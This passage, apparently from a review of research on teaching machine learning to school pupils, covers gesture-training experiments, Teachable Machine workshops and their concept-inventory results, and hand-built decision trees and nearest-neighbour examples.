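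A child could also score 3 out of 3 on labelling and still misunderstand how the system gets from the examples to an answer. Before the activity, one child explained that people had put a huge database of photos into the self-driving car, which then compared what it saw with the database. Hitron and colleagues quote this as one of only two accurate answers. The answer includes the idea that the car needs many examples, but it is also the "stored data" belief that Marx and colleagues count as a misconception. That belief is close to right for the stick, because dynamic time warping compares recordings, but far off for a car's neural network.

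The experiment supports opening labelling and evaluation together instead of one alone. No group saw the features or the model, so the experiment does not show whether opening a third part would have helped these 10- to 13-year-olds or confused them. The warning about overwhelming children therefore remains untested, though Hitron and colleagues think more parts might have been opened without harm.

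### Levels and approaches

A designer who wants to go further needs a way to list the options. The four parts cover only how a model is made, and leave out the people who use it or suffer from its mistakes.

A framework called SEAME has a wider scope. It came out of teacher training in 2018, when Jane Waite and colleagues noticed that some activities about AI were very technical and others were about its effects on society. Waite (2025), in *Three research themes for teaching about AI in classrooms*, gives a sample objective for each of its four levels:

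- Social and ethical: pupils know about bias in AI systems and can say how it affects their lives.
- Application: they can identify everyday examples of AI.
- Model: they can train a simple classifier.
- Engine: they can explain in simple terms how a neural network works.

Many topics can be taught at all four levels. With facial recognition, a class could discuss why some systems identify people with darker skin less accurately, and find out which phones, airports and stadiums use the technology. The pupils could then train a simple emotion detector to see how much its results depend on the data. Waite would leave the technical details of the engine to older students. The gesture stick opened the model level but not the engine level.

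SEAME is useful for noticing what a tool leaves out. For example, a website where children train classifiers may never prompt them to ask who is affected by the errors. But SEAME does not establish what a designer should open first. Waite says that the levels do not dictate a teaching order, and that the best way to use them needs more research.

*Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education* (Morales-Navarro and Kafai, 2024) describes which parts teachers and researchers have chosen to open so far. In data-driven teaching, pupils create a data set, then train and test a model, while the learning algorithm stays hidden. In algorithm-driven teaching, they study how the algorithm works. A third group of studies combines the two.

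*Designing AI Learning Experiences for K-12* (2020), an earlier review, compared 49 works with Long and Magerko's design considerations. As examples of transparency, it cites five works that let learners see how different training data change a model's decisions, but only two that set out the steps of a particular algorithm.

These counts depend a good deal on which tools are easy to build, so even if data-driven teaching is more common, that isn't evidence that children learn more from it. Free websites let a child label pictures and train a model within minutes, while a tool that shows how the algorithm works usually has to be custom-built. Morales-Navarro and Kafai's examples include DoodleIt, which works with sketches, and VotestratesML, which works with voting data.

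Showing pupils only the data and the steps of making a model may leave a gap, because they can hardly correct their ideas about a part of the system they never see. Marx and colleagues found that 83 German ninth-graders (about 14 or 15 years old) learned a good deal about handling data and the steps of making a model, but mostly kept their old ideas about what goes on inside one.

### Revealing the parts in stages

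Gradual disclosure, which Long and Magerko recommend as "Unveil Gradually", is meant to avoid the trade-off by revealing a few parts at a time. It is hard to know when a child is ready for more, and designers have tried several ways to decide.

In the 2018 pilot, each new idea was introduced through a recognition error. Nine boys aged 10 to 12, all with at least a year of Scratch experience, trained a stick to recognise a tennis serve. A researcher produced the stick's answers according to a fixed plan, though the boys thought a computer was judging their gestures. The plan required six standard serves, six different-looking serves and six movements that weren't serves. If a boy had recorded too few serves, the stick failed to recognise new ones. If his examples were too alike, a second researcher asked for a turn and served in an unusual way, which the stick failed to recognise. If he had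 left out negative examples, the second researcher made a similar movement that wasn't a serve, and the stick accepted it as one.

Each failure pointed to one missing idea. After the activity, eight of the nine used all three ideas to describe the training. For a different tennis stroke, eight mentioned at least one idea, five at least two, and two all three. For an everyday scenario, such as a device that detects frightening noises at night, the numbers were eight, five and one. Before the activity, none of the nine had explained the tennis device correctly, and only two had made any sense of the scenario. Hitron and colleagues conclude that designers should introduce different kinds of feedback gradually, starting with the easier ideas.

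The method probably worked so smoothly because a person was running it. A real classifier's errors don't each teach a single lesson. It may reject a serve because there were too few examples, because they were too similar, or because the boy was holding the stick upside down, and the screen looks the same in each case. The pilot also had no comparison group, so some of the boys may have worked out during the second test what answer the researchers wanted.

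The 2019 system had no hidden operator and built the stages into the tasks instead. All the buttons were available from the start, but the first task required only the distinction between moving and not moving. This design is easier to build and more honest than using a hidden operator, but a child may finish a task without noticing the idea it was meant to show.

Older students can explore more technical layers. Broll, Grover and Babb (2022), in *Beyond Black-Boxing*, teach students of early high-school age (about 14 or 15) about optimisation, the process by which training improves a model, and adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool it. The students first try out an idea in an interactive activity. For each smaller goal in the activity, they can then open blocks of code and build that piece themselves. Students who never open the blocks still get the general idea.

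*Interactive Simulation Tool to Enhance Understanding and Programming of Single Layer Perceptron* (2026) takes high-school students through four phases, and by the end they have programmed a perceptron that sorts images into two categories. A perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and gives one answer if the total is high enough and the other if it isn't. It has so few parts that students can examine all of them.

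Another simple addition to an interface is a panel that is off by default. The toy classifier could hide its confidence scores behind a button marked "How sure?", so that percentages don't distract a child who is still busy naming categories. Some children will never press the button, though. Evaluation is poorly suited to such a panel, because the children who only did labelling learned so little without it.

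The other is a view that a teacher unlocks. The teacher might wait until every pair has a working classifier, then switch on the confidence scores for the whole class and ask everyone to hold up a shoe. This keeps the class together and gives them something to discuss, but the quickest pupils have to wait and the timing depends on the teacher's judgement. Software could instead unlock the view when a child's classifier reaches a certain accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of understanding, since a child with a red sofa can reach 100% by luck.

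Morales-Navarro and Kafai also draw on an older distinction between two kinds of scaffolding, or temporary support for a learner. Black-box scaffolding does part of the work out of sight so the learner can do the rest, while glass-box scaffolding lets the learner see how the support works and gradually take over. A tool that picks the features automatically provides black-box scaffolding. It moves to glass-box scaffolding if it lists the features it picked and later asks the child to choose some.

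Whatever the method, the early stages of an explanation have to be true as well as simple. A seven-year-old can easily follow "The computer looks through your pictures for the closest one", but this is wrong for most image recognisers, and the child would have to unlearn it later. "The computer used your pictures to set its numbers" is just as short, and the child can keep it as the tool adds detail.

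Teachers can also reveal how AI works in stages over a whole course, using a different system at each step. Whyte and colleagues found 11 studies in which pupils moved from written rules to data-based models they could still read, and five in which they moved from readable models to opaque ones. In one of the rare courses with all three types, pupils studied pictures of leaves to find useful features, built a decision tree by hand, and then looked at the principles and limits of Seek, an app that identifies leaves. They could inspect the features and model of their own small system, but not the app's model.

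This is a sensible workaround for a model that nobody can read, but it works only if pupils see how the tree resembles the app and how it differs. Whyte and colleagues worry that children used to ordinary programs will expect to be able to inspect every system, and will struggle when they can't. These expectations start early in England, where schools teach algorithms from age 5. Waite says there is no research yet on whether children should meet rule-based or data-based systems first.

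The arguments for gradual disclosure are reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Neither of Hitron's studies compared children who saw the parts in stages with children who saw them all at once, and Whyte and colleagues mapped the different routes through a course without measuring which worked best.

### Opening the model as well as the data

Ferraioli and Lehner (2026), in *Should we open the Black Box?*, investigate transparency in school machine-learning education.

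A plan for a student project at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, shows how researchers could study what the gesture experiment left out. EPFL's *Impact of glass-boxing the Machine Learning pipeline on learning* describes a website on which users predict whether a dinosaur ate plants or meat. It is a design without results, and it names no age group. The website would have three modes:

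- In the glass-box mode, users collect the data from field notes, deal with errors and unclear entries, and build a decision tree by dragging its parts into place.
- In the grey-box mode, they do the same work on the data and choose the features, but a "Train AI" button builds the tree.
- In the black-box mode, they get finished data that they can't change, and simply press "Train".

The glass-box mode would also show a number for how mixed each branch of the tree is. One common measure is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each category's share. A branch with five plant-eaters and five meat-eaters scores 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a question about teeth leaves nine plant-eaters and one meat-eater on a branch, that branch scores 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. A branch with only one kind scores 0. A user could try different questions to lower the number, which is roughly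 what the "Train AI" button would do automatically.

Comparing the first two modes would show whether building the model by hand adds anything for people who have already worked on the data. Comparing the second and third would be harder to interpret, because the grey-box users both prepare the data and choose the features, and either could explain a difference. The plan also has no mode in which users get finished data and build the tree themselves. Without it, the project can't show whether opening the model would be enough by itself, which would matter to a teacher with a single lesson and no time for messy field notes.

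## What do pupils learn by training a model they cannot see inside?

In one mode of the planned EPFL website, users would prepare the data themselves and then press a button to build the model. Many school lessons already work this way. Marx and colleagues note that data-driven teaching made up 55% of the studies in Morales-Navarro and Kafai's review. This approach gives pupils plenty of practice with data, but it is less clear whether they better understand what the model does with it. Marx and colleagues tested both after a workshop with Google's Teachable Machine.

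### Training a model in Teachable Machine

Pupils use Teachable Machine much as the child with the bear and the dinosaur did. Google's *Teachable Machine 2.0 makes AI easier for everyone* describes three steps: gathering examples, training the model, and testing and tweaking it. The pictures appear as thumbnails in each category's box. After training, a preview shows percentages that change as the pupil turns the toy in front of the camera. If the answers are poor, the pupil deletes bad pictures, adds better ones and trains the model again. The same steps work for sounds and body poses. The examples stay on the pupil's computer unless someone saves the project to Google Drive.

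Curious pupils can open two more panels. The "Advanced" settings, which Siddiqui (2023) describes in a tutorial for historians, control how many times the program goes through the pictures, how many it handles at once and how large each adjustment is. *Workshop*, a set of class exercises, also uses a panel called "under the hood", which shows graphs of the training, the accuracy for each category and a table of the categories the model confuses.

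Even with both panels open, a pupil cannot see how the model gets from a picture to a percentage. Most of the processing happens in MobileNet, the tool's ready-made network, which can recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Siddiqui explains that its earlier layers detect edges and shapes, and that only the final layer changes to fit the pupil's categories. A few dozen pictures are therefore enough to train the model, and a pupil could easily conclude that a computer never needs more.

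The first version of Teachable Machine had no separate training step. A pupil held down a button to record examples and released it to see the result. Google Design's *Designing (and Learning From) a Teachable Machine* explains that the team considered separate modes for training and use, but decided against them because people took longer to get a model running and because the team thought beginners could do without the two terms. Combining the modes blurred a distinction that many pupils already get wrong, since they think a model keeps learning while people use it.

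The first version of Teachable Machine worked differently inside from the current one. Coral's *Embedded Teachable Machine*, which recreates the first version on a small computer, stores a list of numbers summarising each example and classifies new pictures by the nearest-neighbour method. A pupil who said that the computer kept the examples and looked for the nearest one would therefore be nearly right about the first version, although it kept numbers and not pictures, but wrong about the current one. The pupil could hardly discover this mistake from the screen.

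### The Finnish version

Researchers at the University of Eastern Finland made their own version for pupils in grades 4 to 9 as part of the Generation AI project. *Pedagogical Framework for Cultivating Children's Data Agency and Creative Abilities* (Kahila, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it keeps Google's layout but adds dozens of functions. Pupils can link each category to an action and turn the finished classifier into an app, which friends can open with a QR code.

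The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Opening the box* describes a demonstration with hand puppets by Matti Tedre, one of the tool's developers. Tedre trained a model to recognise an empty background, a bunny, a calm wolf and an angry wolf, and gave each category its own sound, picture or both. Pupils making a similar app must plan and try out the classifier before the tool lets them build the app's behaviour.

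The phone app also makes errors easier to find. When pupils carry it around the classroom, the model may fail because the light has changed or someone is wearing a different shirt. A face recogniser trained mostly on fair-haired pupils may not work for a classmate with brown hair. Pupils who test a model only at the desk where they took the training pictures would probably miss these errors.

The developers want pupils to have a "line of sight" from the data to the app's behaviour, with all the important steps visible, but the learning algorithm is still hidden. Tedre (2023) announced the tool as compatible with models made in Google's version, so it presumably turns a picture into a percentage in much the same way. It goes a little further in one respect, since a University of Eastern Finland list of what the tool covers includes an activation map, a type of heat map.

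In spring 2023, 213 fourth- and seventh-graders (aged roughly 10 to 14) from 12 classes used the tool in three workshops of two to three hours each. Kahila and colleagues describe the teaching in detail but do not analyse what the pupils learned. The German study is more useful for measurements of learning.

### A museum app in three hours

The 83 pupils in Marx and colleagues' study were ninth-graders, about 14 or 15 years old, who had not studied machine learning at school. They took a test in class, came to the university for a three-hour workshop, and took the test again as soon as it ended.

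The pupils had to make an app that could recognise the artworks in a museum. After discussing everyday AI, including face recognition and text generation, they worked in pairs to photograph 3D-printed figurines from several angles. They swapped figurines with other pairs to make their data more varied. Then they trained a classifier in Teachable Machine and tested it on prepared pictures with different backgrounds and camera angles.

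The pupils calculated three measures of the model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. For a single figurine, precision is the share of pictures labelled as that figurine that actually show it, and recall is the share of pictures of that figurine that the model labels correctly. For example, a model that labels every picture as a horse has perfect recall for horses but poor precision.

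Next, the pupils discussed blurred pictures and distracting backgrounds, improved their data and trained the model again. They put the retrained model into a simulated museum app, which let the teacher explain the difference between training a model and using it. At the end of the workshop, the teacher used a decision tree and a game to show the pupils the inside of a simple model.

*Workshopkonzept zur Entwicklung einer intelligenten Museumsapp* (Marx and Bergner, 2023) lists three goals for an earlier version of the workshop: pupils should go through the steps of making a model, become aware of how people influence it, and distinguish training from use. None of these goals concerns how the model works internally, so the pupils may well have learned less about that.

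### A test built from misconceptions

The test was a concept inventory, a questionnaire whose wrong answers are beliefs that pupils are known to hold, so a wrong answer can show what a pupil believes. Marx and Bergner describe its development in *Vorstellung eines Concept Inventory zum maschinellen Lernen (CIML)*. They began with interviews and earlier research, tried out versions on more than 100 pupils, and asked 38 AI experts to fill it in. Then they gave a revised version to 231 tenth-graders (aged about 15 or 16).

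The inventory has 14 questions, two on each of seven concepts. One question in each pair is about a phone that unlocks by face, and the other is about ChatGPT. Twelve questions list statements for pupils to mark true or false, with a point for each correct judgement. In the other two, pupils choose one statement. The maximum score is 51.

The average score rose from 26.41 before the workshop to 31.04 after it. A rise this consistent is very unlikely to be chance (t(82) = 8.74, p < .001). To judge its size, Marx and colleagues used the normalised gain, which is the actual gain divided by the largest gain that was possible:

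normalised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (maximum score − score before)

= (31.04 − 26.41) ÷ (51 − 26.41) = 4.63 ÷ 24.59 = 0.188

The pupils therefore gained just under a fifth of the points they had been missing. The measure allows for different starting points. For example, a class that rises from 40 to 42 has gained 18% of the 11 points it could have gained.

By convention, a normalised gain below 0.3 is low and one from 0.3 to 0.7 is medium. The convention comes from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of about 6,000 physics students, in which courses without interactive methods typically had gains near 0.2. This standard seems harsh for a three-hour workshop, since those courses lasted much longer.

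The total score is also hard to interpret, because each list has only one correct statement and pupils earn most of the points by rejecting wrong ones. A pupil who marked every statement on the lists false would score about 37, well above the average even after the workshop. Answering by coin toss would give about 25, close to the average before the workshop. A rise in the total could therefore come partly from pupils becoming more suspicious of statements in general, so the results for individual concepts are more informative.

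### What improved and what didn't

The table gives the normalised gain wherever the change was statistically significant after correcting for 14 tests. A dash means the change was not significant.

| Concept | What pupils should understand | Face recognition | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developers cannot simply read the trained numbers, so they have to test the model | 0.305 | 0.383 |
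| Phase separation | A model learns in training, not in use | 0.283 | 0.359 |
| Data selection | Developers decide which data to use | – | 0.517 |
| Data quality | The data must represent the problem well | – | – |
| Statistical models | The results are probabilities | – | – |
| Implementation | Developers write the training procedure, not the numbers it produces | – | – |
| Model generation | The model captures patterns and then no longer needs the data | – | – |

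The three concepts on which pupils improved correspond to what they did, which was to choose pictures, test a model, and move it from the training page into an app. Marx and colleagues conclude that data-driven teaching works well for learning about data handling and the developer's part in shaping the results, but has a limited effect on fuller understanding.

However, working on a topic did not guarantee that pupils learned it. They spent a good part of the workshop on blur, backgrounds and camera angles, but their answers to the two questions on data quality did not improve significantly, although their answers to some individual statements in the text questions did. Many pupils may already have known that bad pictures make a bad model, or they may have learned this about figurines and not applied it to phones.

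The result for statistical models is also disappointing, because Teachable Machine shows a percentage for every picture. Pupils can evidently watch these percentages for an hour or more without concluding that a phone also uses probabilities. But the test wasn't very sensitive on this concept. Each of the two questions about it allowed only one choice, so a pupil who partly understood the idea got no credit.

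### The stored pictures

The belief that a model stores its examples and looks them up persisted among pupils after the workshop. Marx and colleagues had predicted this, and had even feared that the workshop might reinforce the belief, because the tool hides what would contradict it. They found no sign that the belief became stronger.

The belief that the model looks for a matching picture lasts because it fits what pupils see. Their pictures stay on the screen next to the preview before, during and after training. When the model names a figurine correctly, "it found my picture" explains this just as well as "my pictures changed its numbers". If the model fails on a new background, a pupil can suppose that it had no matching picture to find. The usual remedy, adding more pictures, makes sense under either explanation.

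To choose between the two explanations, a pupil needs an activity for which they predict different results. For instance, a teacher could export the trained model to a computer that has none of the pictures and ask the class whether the model will still work. The pupils in the museum workshop came close to this when they moved their models into the app. The teacher used that step to teach the difference between training a model and using it, which the pupils learned, but did not ask them where the pictures had gone.

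Two other results suggest that the workshop changed beliefs selectively. Pupils' answers improved on six statements about continuous learning and one about models finding their own data, two ideas the lesson directly contradicted. The number of misconceptions a pupil started with did not significantly affect how many more correct statements the pupil recognised afterwards. Marx and colleagues infer that teachers who only want to convey the main concepts may not need to adapt such lessons to pupils' earlier ideas. The test is weak evidence for this, because the average pupil began near the level of guessing and many of the "misconceptions" it counted may have been guesses.

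### The rules a text model learns itself

The pupils did worse on one point after the workshop, with fewer accepting the correct statement that ChatGPT "generates text using rules it has learned itself".

Marx and colleagues think the workshop may have put too much emphasis on the role of people. It taught pupils that developers choose the data, test the model and decide when it is good enough. Some pupils may have concluded that the model contributes nothing of its own. Two earlier studies also found that pupils saw AI systems as less autonomous after lessons about AI.

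Some of the results fit this explanation. Awareness of human influence was already one of the workshop's goals in 2023, and the largest gain on the test, 0.517, was on the question about who selects ChatGPT's data (the developers).

Other results fit less well with the idea that pupils came to believe people do everything. That belief should also have led more of them to say that developers program the model's behaviour, but answers to the implementation questions, which cover this, did not change significantly in either context. Marx and colleagues also report the fall only for text, though the same emphasis on people should have affected answers about face recognition too.

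The pupils may instead have overapplied a correct lesson they had just learned, that a finished model doesn't keep learning by itself while people use it. A pupil in a hurry could read "rules it has learned itself" to mean that the model does keep learning, and reject the statement. The word "rules" may also have confused them, since pupils often associate it with programs that people write. General suspicion is a weaker explanation, because it should have lowered the scores for the other correct statements too.

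The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because pupils only marked the statement true or false. Asking a dozen of them to explain their answer aloud would probably help more than another 83 questionnaires. Until then, a teacher can guard against both of the more likely mistakes by telling pupils, "People chose the examples and the training method, but the model's numbers came from the training, and they don't change when you chat with it."

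### From figurines to phones and chatbots

Marx and colleagues found that pupils' answers about ChatGPT changed more than their answers about face recognition, even though the pupils had worked only with images. They see this as a sign that pupils struggle to apply what they learn from a classroom tool to everyday AI, and that their ideas depend on the context.

Pupils did better on the chatbot than on the phone that recognises faces, even though the phone is much closer to Teachable Machine. Difficulty transferring what they had learned doesn't explain this on its own, because it should have made them do worst on the chatbot.

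One reason may be the choice of example. A phone's owner sets up face unlock by looking into the camera for a few seconds, which to a pupil looks like training the model with one's own pictures. But engineers trained the model long before on other people's faces, and the phone uses it to compare the owner's stored record with whoever is holding the phone. The museum app had no equivalent setup step. Pupils who applied the workshop's lessons to their phones would therefore have met something that seemed to contradict those lessons, whereas few can have had any experience of setting up ChatGPT.

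The difference between the text and face contexts may also be smaller than it sounds. The gains for evaluation and phase separation were only about 0.08 higher for text. The gain for data selection was significant for text and not for faces, but that doesn't prove the two gains differed significantly. Marx and colleagues tested each context separately and report no direct comparison.

Pupils in Finland had similar difficulties. Henriikka Vartiainen and colleagues carried out an exploratory case study in which sixth-graders (about 12 years old) designed machine learning applications together. According to Marx and colleagues, the pupils engaged productively with the ideas but often struggled to relate them to applications they knew. *Machine learning for middle schoolers* (2021) sets out the Finnish team's framework, in which pupils design their own apps, but this doesn't seem to be enough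 to help them explain other apps.

The later Finnish workshops began with the apps the pupils already used. Each pupil looked for AI in their own social media, then groups picked one service and discussed what data it collected, why, and what the risks were. The pupils started training models only after the teacher had explained how YouTube compares a viewer with others who watched the same videos. This order is sensible, but the German workshop also started with everyday examples and returned to them briefly to explain that both used machine learning. It may work better to go back to the phone or the chatbot after the practical work and ask who did each of the pupils' steps there, and with what data.

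### What a comparison group would add

The German study had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the same questions twice or from talking about AI with classmates between the tests. The second test came straight after the workshop, so it can't show what the pupils remembered a month later. These limitations weaken the evidence for the gains more than the evidence that some wrong beliefs persisted, because pupils who had seen the questions before and had just finished the workshop should have found it easier to give up a wrong answer. Even so, with 83 pupils and a strict statistical correction, the study could have missed small improvements in those beliefs.

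Marx and colleagues recruited the pupils by convenience, mostly as whole classes, and warn that the results apply to this workshop, not to data-driven teaching in general. Their counts of boys, girls and pupils of unspecified sex add up to 84, one more than the sample size. This is probably a slip, and it affects none of the results.

Pupils may learn more when they have more time. *Study of an effective machine learning-integrated science curriculum for high school youth* (Rabinowitz, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes a 75-hour summer course for high-school students (roughly 14 to 18 years old) at the American Museum of Natural History in New York. The course introduced Teachable Machine in the first week, and students later used code and interactive tools. Their knowledge and skills rose by 1.083 standard deviations, which would normally count as a large effect.

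That figure is closer to the German one than it seems. The German pupils' scores rose by 4.63 points, about 0.8 of the standard deviation of their first scores, so the same result looks small as a normalised gain and large as an effect size. The American students had 25 times as many hours and took a different test. Like Marx and colleagues, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared scores before and after the teaching, so their result cannot show how much Teachable Machine contributed.

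The gesture-stick experiment by Hitron and colleagues compared groups, and it supports the finding that pupils learn about data by working with it and testing the result. But none of its groups could look inside the model. To test whether the storage belief persists because the model is hidden, researchers would need to compare two classes that do the same work with data, only one of which also examines how a model uses it.

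Other kinds of teaching might change the persistent misconceptions. Marx and colleagues recommend conceptual change texts, which address a misconception directly and explain why it is wrong. In a 2024 study by Kreinsen and colleagues, pupils who used such texts improved significantly on the misconception that people program all of a model's behaviour, though the study did not report by how much. Marx and colleagues also agree with researchers who want pupils to explore models and learning algorithms themselves. Their workshop included a demonstration of a decision tree, but pupils' answers about the inside of models hardly changed. A brief look at the end of a lesson is probably not enough.

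## How can a model's decision steps be made visible?

The German museum workshop showed how the model works inside only in a short demonstration at the end. Other courses start with the inner workings, using models small enough for a pupil to work through on paper. Decision trees and nearest neighbours suit this because both need little more than comparing numbers, and an example with six foods is enough to show every step.

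### Six foods and an avocado

Suppose a ten-year-old has six cards, each listing the rounded amounts of fat and sugar in 100 grams of a food. The child has labelled each food "everyday" or "treat" and wants a model to label an avocado, which has about 15 g of fat and 1 g of sugar.

| Food | Fat (g) | Sugar (g) | Label | Distance from avocado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0 | 5 | everyday | 15.5 |
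| Apple | 0 | 10 | everyday | 17.5 |
| Plain yoghurt | 4 | 5 | everyday | 11.7 |
| Jelly sweets | 0 | 50 | treat | 51.2 |
| Croissant | 24 | 7 | treat | 10.8 |
| Crisps | 33 | 1 | treat | 18.0 |

To build a decision tree, the child looks for the single question that sorts the cards best. A question might be "Does it have more than 14 g of fat?" The child deals the cards into two piles according to the answer, gives each pile the label that most of its cards have, and counts the cards that don't fit. It is enough to try the points halfway between neighbouring values:

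- For fat, a limit of 2 g gives two errors, 14 g gives one and 28.5 g gives two.
- For sugar, limits of 3 g, 6 g and 30 g give two errors each, and 8.5 g gives three.

The best question is therefore "more than 14 g of fat?" The croissant and the crisps are above the limit, and both are treats, so that pile is finished. The other pile contains three everyday foods and the jelly sweets. The child repeats the search on these four cards and finds that "more than 30 g of sugar?" removes the last error. The tree now has two questions. A food with more than 14 g of fat is a treat. A food with less fat is a treat if it has more than 30 g of sugar, and otherwise it is an everyday food.

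The avocado has 15 g of fat, so the first question classifies it as a treat and its sugar is never considered. Many people would disagree with that result, but the child can see which step produced it. Any limit between 4 g and 24 g would have sorted the six cards equally well, and a limit of 20 g would have made the avocado an everyday food. Engel, Erickson and Martignon (2019) include choices that seem haphazard, and how to justify them, among the main difficulties of teaching classification trees. Here the choice of limit is arbitrary because the child has no card for a food with between 4 g and 24 g of fat, and needs one.

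For the nearest-neighbour method, the child marks each food as a dot on squared paper, with fat along one side and sugar along the other, and measures from the avocado to each dot. A ruler will do, or an older pupil can use Pythagoras:

distance = √(difference in fat² + difference in sugar²)

The distance from the avocado to the yoghurt is √(11² + 4²) = √137, or about 11.7. The three nearest foods are the croissant, the yoghurt and the carrot. Two of them are everyday foods, so the avocado is classed as an everyday food by two votes to one. If the child uses only the nearest food, the croissant, the avocado is classed as a treat again.

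Both methods are easy to follow, but they can teach pupils different things about AI. Without the six cards and the chart, a child can still use the tree, because it needs only its two questions, but can't use the nearest-neighbour method, because the cards are the model. A trained neural network also works without its training examples, so a teacher who uses only nearest neighbours may strengthen the belief that AI relies on stored examples, which persisted after the German workshop. The risk with the tree is that its questions look like rules a programmer would write. Pupils need to work the questions out from the cards to see that the limits came from the data.

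### Building trees from data cards

Researchers at Paderborn University in Germany have taught decision trees this way to pupils aged 11 and 12. *Teaching and Learning to Construct Data-Based Decision Trees Using Data Cards* (Fleischer, Podworny and Biehler, 2024) describes an eight-week unit in which pupils labelled foods as recommendable or not, built trees by hand with a simplified version of a machine learning algorithm, and checked the trees on test data. The researchers conclude that pupils of this age can learn the topic. Testing matters because a tree can fit the cards it was built from perfectly and still fail on others, as the tree in the avocado example did.

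*Grade 6 Students' Perception and Use of Data-Based Decision Trees* (Podworny, Fleischer and Hüsing, 2022) measured what pupils could do after a nine-lesson version with 55 food cards. Five computer science teachers taught the lessons at four schools. Several lessons later, 233 pupils, most of them 11 or 12, filled in a questionnaire. It showed them a finished tree and a new card for strawberries, with 0.2 g of fat and 5.0 g of sugar. On the correct path, fat was below the 7.5 g limit and sugar below the 12.5 g limit, which led to "rather recommendable".

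Almost all the pupils, 223 of them (96%), gave the right answer. Their written reasons were weaker:

- 81 pupils (35%) explained the path completely, most of them by comparing the strawberry's values with both limits.
- 40 (17%) gave part of the explanation, for instance that the strawberry was always below the limit.
- 74 (32%) wrote too little, or too vaguely, to show whether they understood. One wrote that the strawberry was recommendable "because the AI has classified the food".
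- 30 (13%) relied on what they already knew about strawberries, such as that "they are healthy".
- 8 (3%) took a wrong branch and compared carbohydrates instead of sugar, perhaps because they had confused the signs ≤ and >.

The 96% is therefore a generous estimate of how many pupils could use the tree. There were only two answers, and any child who knows that fruit is healthy could choose the right one without looking at the tree. At least one pupil who followed the wrong branch still reached the right answer. A food whose result surprises people, like the avocado, would have been a better test. The pupils' written explanations are more convincing evidence, though some of the vague ones may come from pupils who understood the tree but disliked writing.

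Podworny and colleagues favour opening the model because a hidden building process may seem mystical to children. They see their results as new evidence that this is possible with decision trees. However, the questionnaire results concern following a finished tree. The researchers left pupils' ideas about how a model is built and why it works for later analysis.

*Unplugged Decision Trees for AI Classification in Primary Education* (2026), a study from the University of Split in Croatia, tested whether pupils could build decision trees as well as follow them. Working without computers, 41 pupils aged 10 and 11 sorted pictures of vehicles. Of these pupils, 61% successfully made their own tree, and 71% classified new pictures correctly with a tree they were given. Typical mistakes included using subjective criteria, leaving branches unfinished, and relying on everyday knowledge instead of the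 data.

In interviews with high-school students, *Exploring students’ constructions of data-based decision trees after an introductory teaching unit* (Fleischer and Biehler, 2025) found that some also chose questions for their trees from everyday knowledge of the topic rather than from the data. Hiding what the data were about seemed to help. In the food example, a teacher could rename fat and sugar "A" and "B" and the labels "red" and "blue", so that the child would have to count errors, as a computer does. But the lesson would then lose its subject, and 70% of the pupils in the Paderborn survey had liked working with food. A teacher could hide the names while the class builds the tree and reveal them before the class discusses whether it makes sense.

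Building a model on paper also limits what pupils can do with it afterwards. *Data, Trees, and Forests* (2023), a paper on teaching decision trees in schools, notes that activities without a computer demonstrate a concept well but don't let pupils use it to create their own programs. Programming courses do, but the skills they require are a considerable barrier in secondary schools.

### Views of a child's own model

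Machine Learning for Kids, a website where children train models and use them in Scratch projects, partly avoids that barrier. It trains the model automatically, and its developer has added two displays of what happens inside the model.

The decision-tree display is for projects whose examples are numbers. Lane, in *Explaining machine learning with decision trees*, uses a simple Pac-Man game as an example. Each time the player presses an arrow key, the game records the positions of Pac-Man and the ghost as four numbers, labelled with the direction chosen. If Pac-Man is at (3, 4), the ghost is at (6, 5) and the player presses "down", the numbers 3, 4, 6, 5 become an example of "down". The site trains a tree on these examples and draws the whole tree. When the child types in a new pair of positions, the display highlights the path from the top of the tree to the answer.

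The display shows the tree from the child's own project, so the explanation matches the model exactly. However, even the Pac-Man tree soon becomes large, and one for noughts and crosses, with nine possible moves, can become very large, so Lane added controls for zooming and moving around. A child can follow one highlighted path through such a tree but can hardly take in the whole. The display also starts from the finished tree, so it shows how the questions produce an answer but not how training chose them. A reader who commented on Lane's post asked for the steps that lead to the tree. The card activities supply those steps and would go well with the display.

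For text projects, the site trains a neural network, and Lane, in *Explaining ML with neural networks*, describes a display that leads the child through its training. A child who is making a voice assistant might have typed "switch the fan on" as an example of the command "fan on". The display turns this sentence into numbers by counting words, using words that are common in the child's own examples. It then shows how the numbers pass through a diagram of circles joined by lines. Each line has a weight and each circle has an extra number called a bias:

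value of a circle = (input 1 × weight 1) + (input 2 × weight 2) + … + bias

At the end, each command has a score. The display compares the scores with the right answer, which is 100% for "fan on" and 0% for the others, and adjusts each weight and bias slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After going through a few examples slowly, it animates the rest.

This display shows what happens to the examples. The child can watch a sentence go in and change some numbers before the next one follows. But Lane states that it is not an accurate picture of the child's model, which would be too complicated to show. The display leaves out most of the network and counts words, whereas the real model also uses their order. With word counts alone, "turn on the fan not the light" and "turn on the light not the fan" would be identical. A child could reasonably conclude that the assistant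 can't tell these apart, and may be wrong. Lane links to further reading on the real method, but a sentence saying "your model also looks at word order" would be safer for children who never follow the link.

In both posts, Lane describes how the displays work and mentions having watched children learn from using the site, but reports no study of either display.

### Robots that learn in view

A robot with one or two sensors suits such displays because it has few inputs to draw and its mistakes are easy to see. *Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) presents a free website that connects to LEGO kits and teaches three machine learning methods with three machines. It requires no programming.

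The Fruit Detector uses nearest neighbours to tell apples from bananas. A colour sensor and a sliding gauge measure each fruit's colour and length, and a website plots the fruit as a dot. For an unknown fruit, the website draws lines to the nearest dots. Pupils can change how many neighbours the model uses, display the border between the apple and banana regions, and delete or relabel examples. They also measure an orange, which the model can only classify as an apple or a banana, and deliberately mislabel some fruit to see how the border changes.

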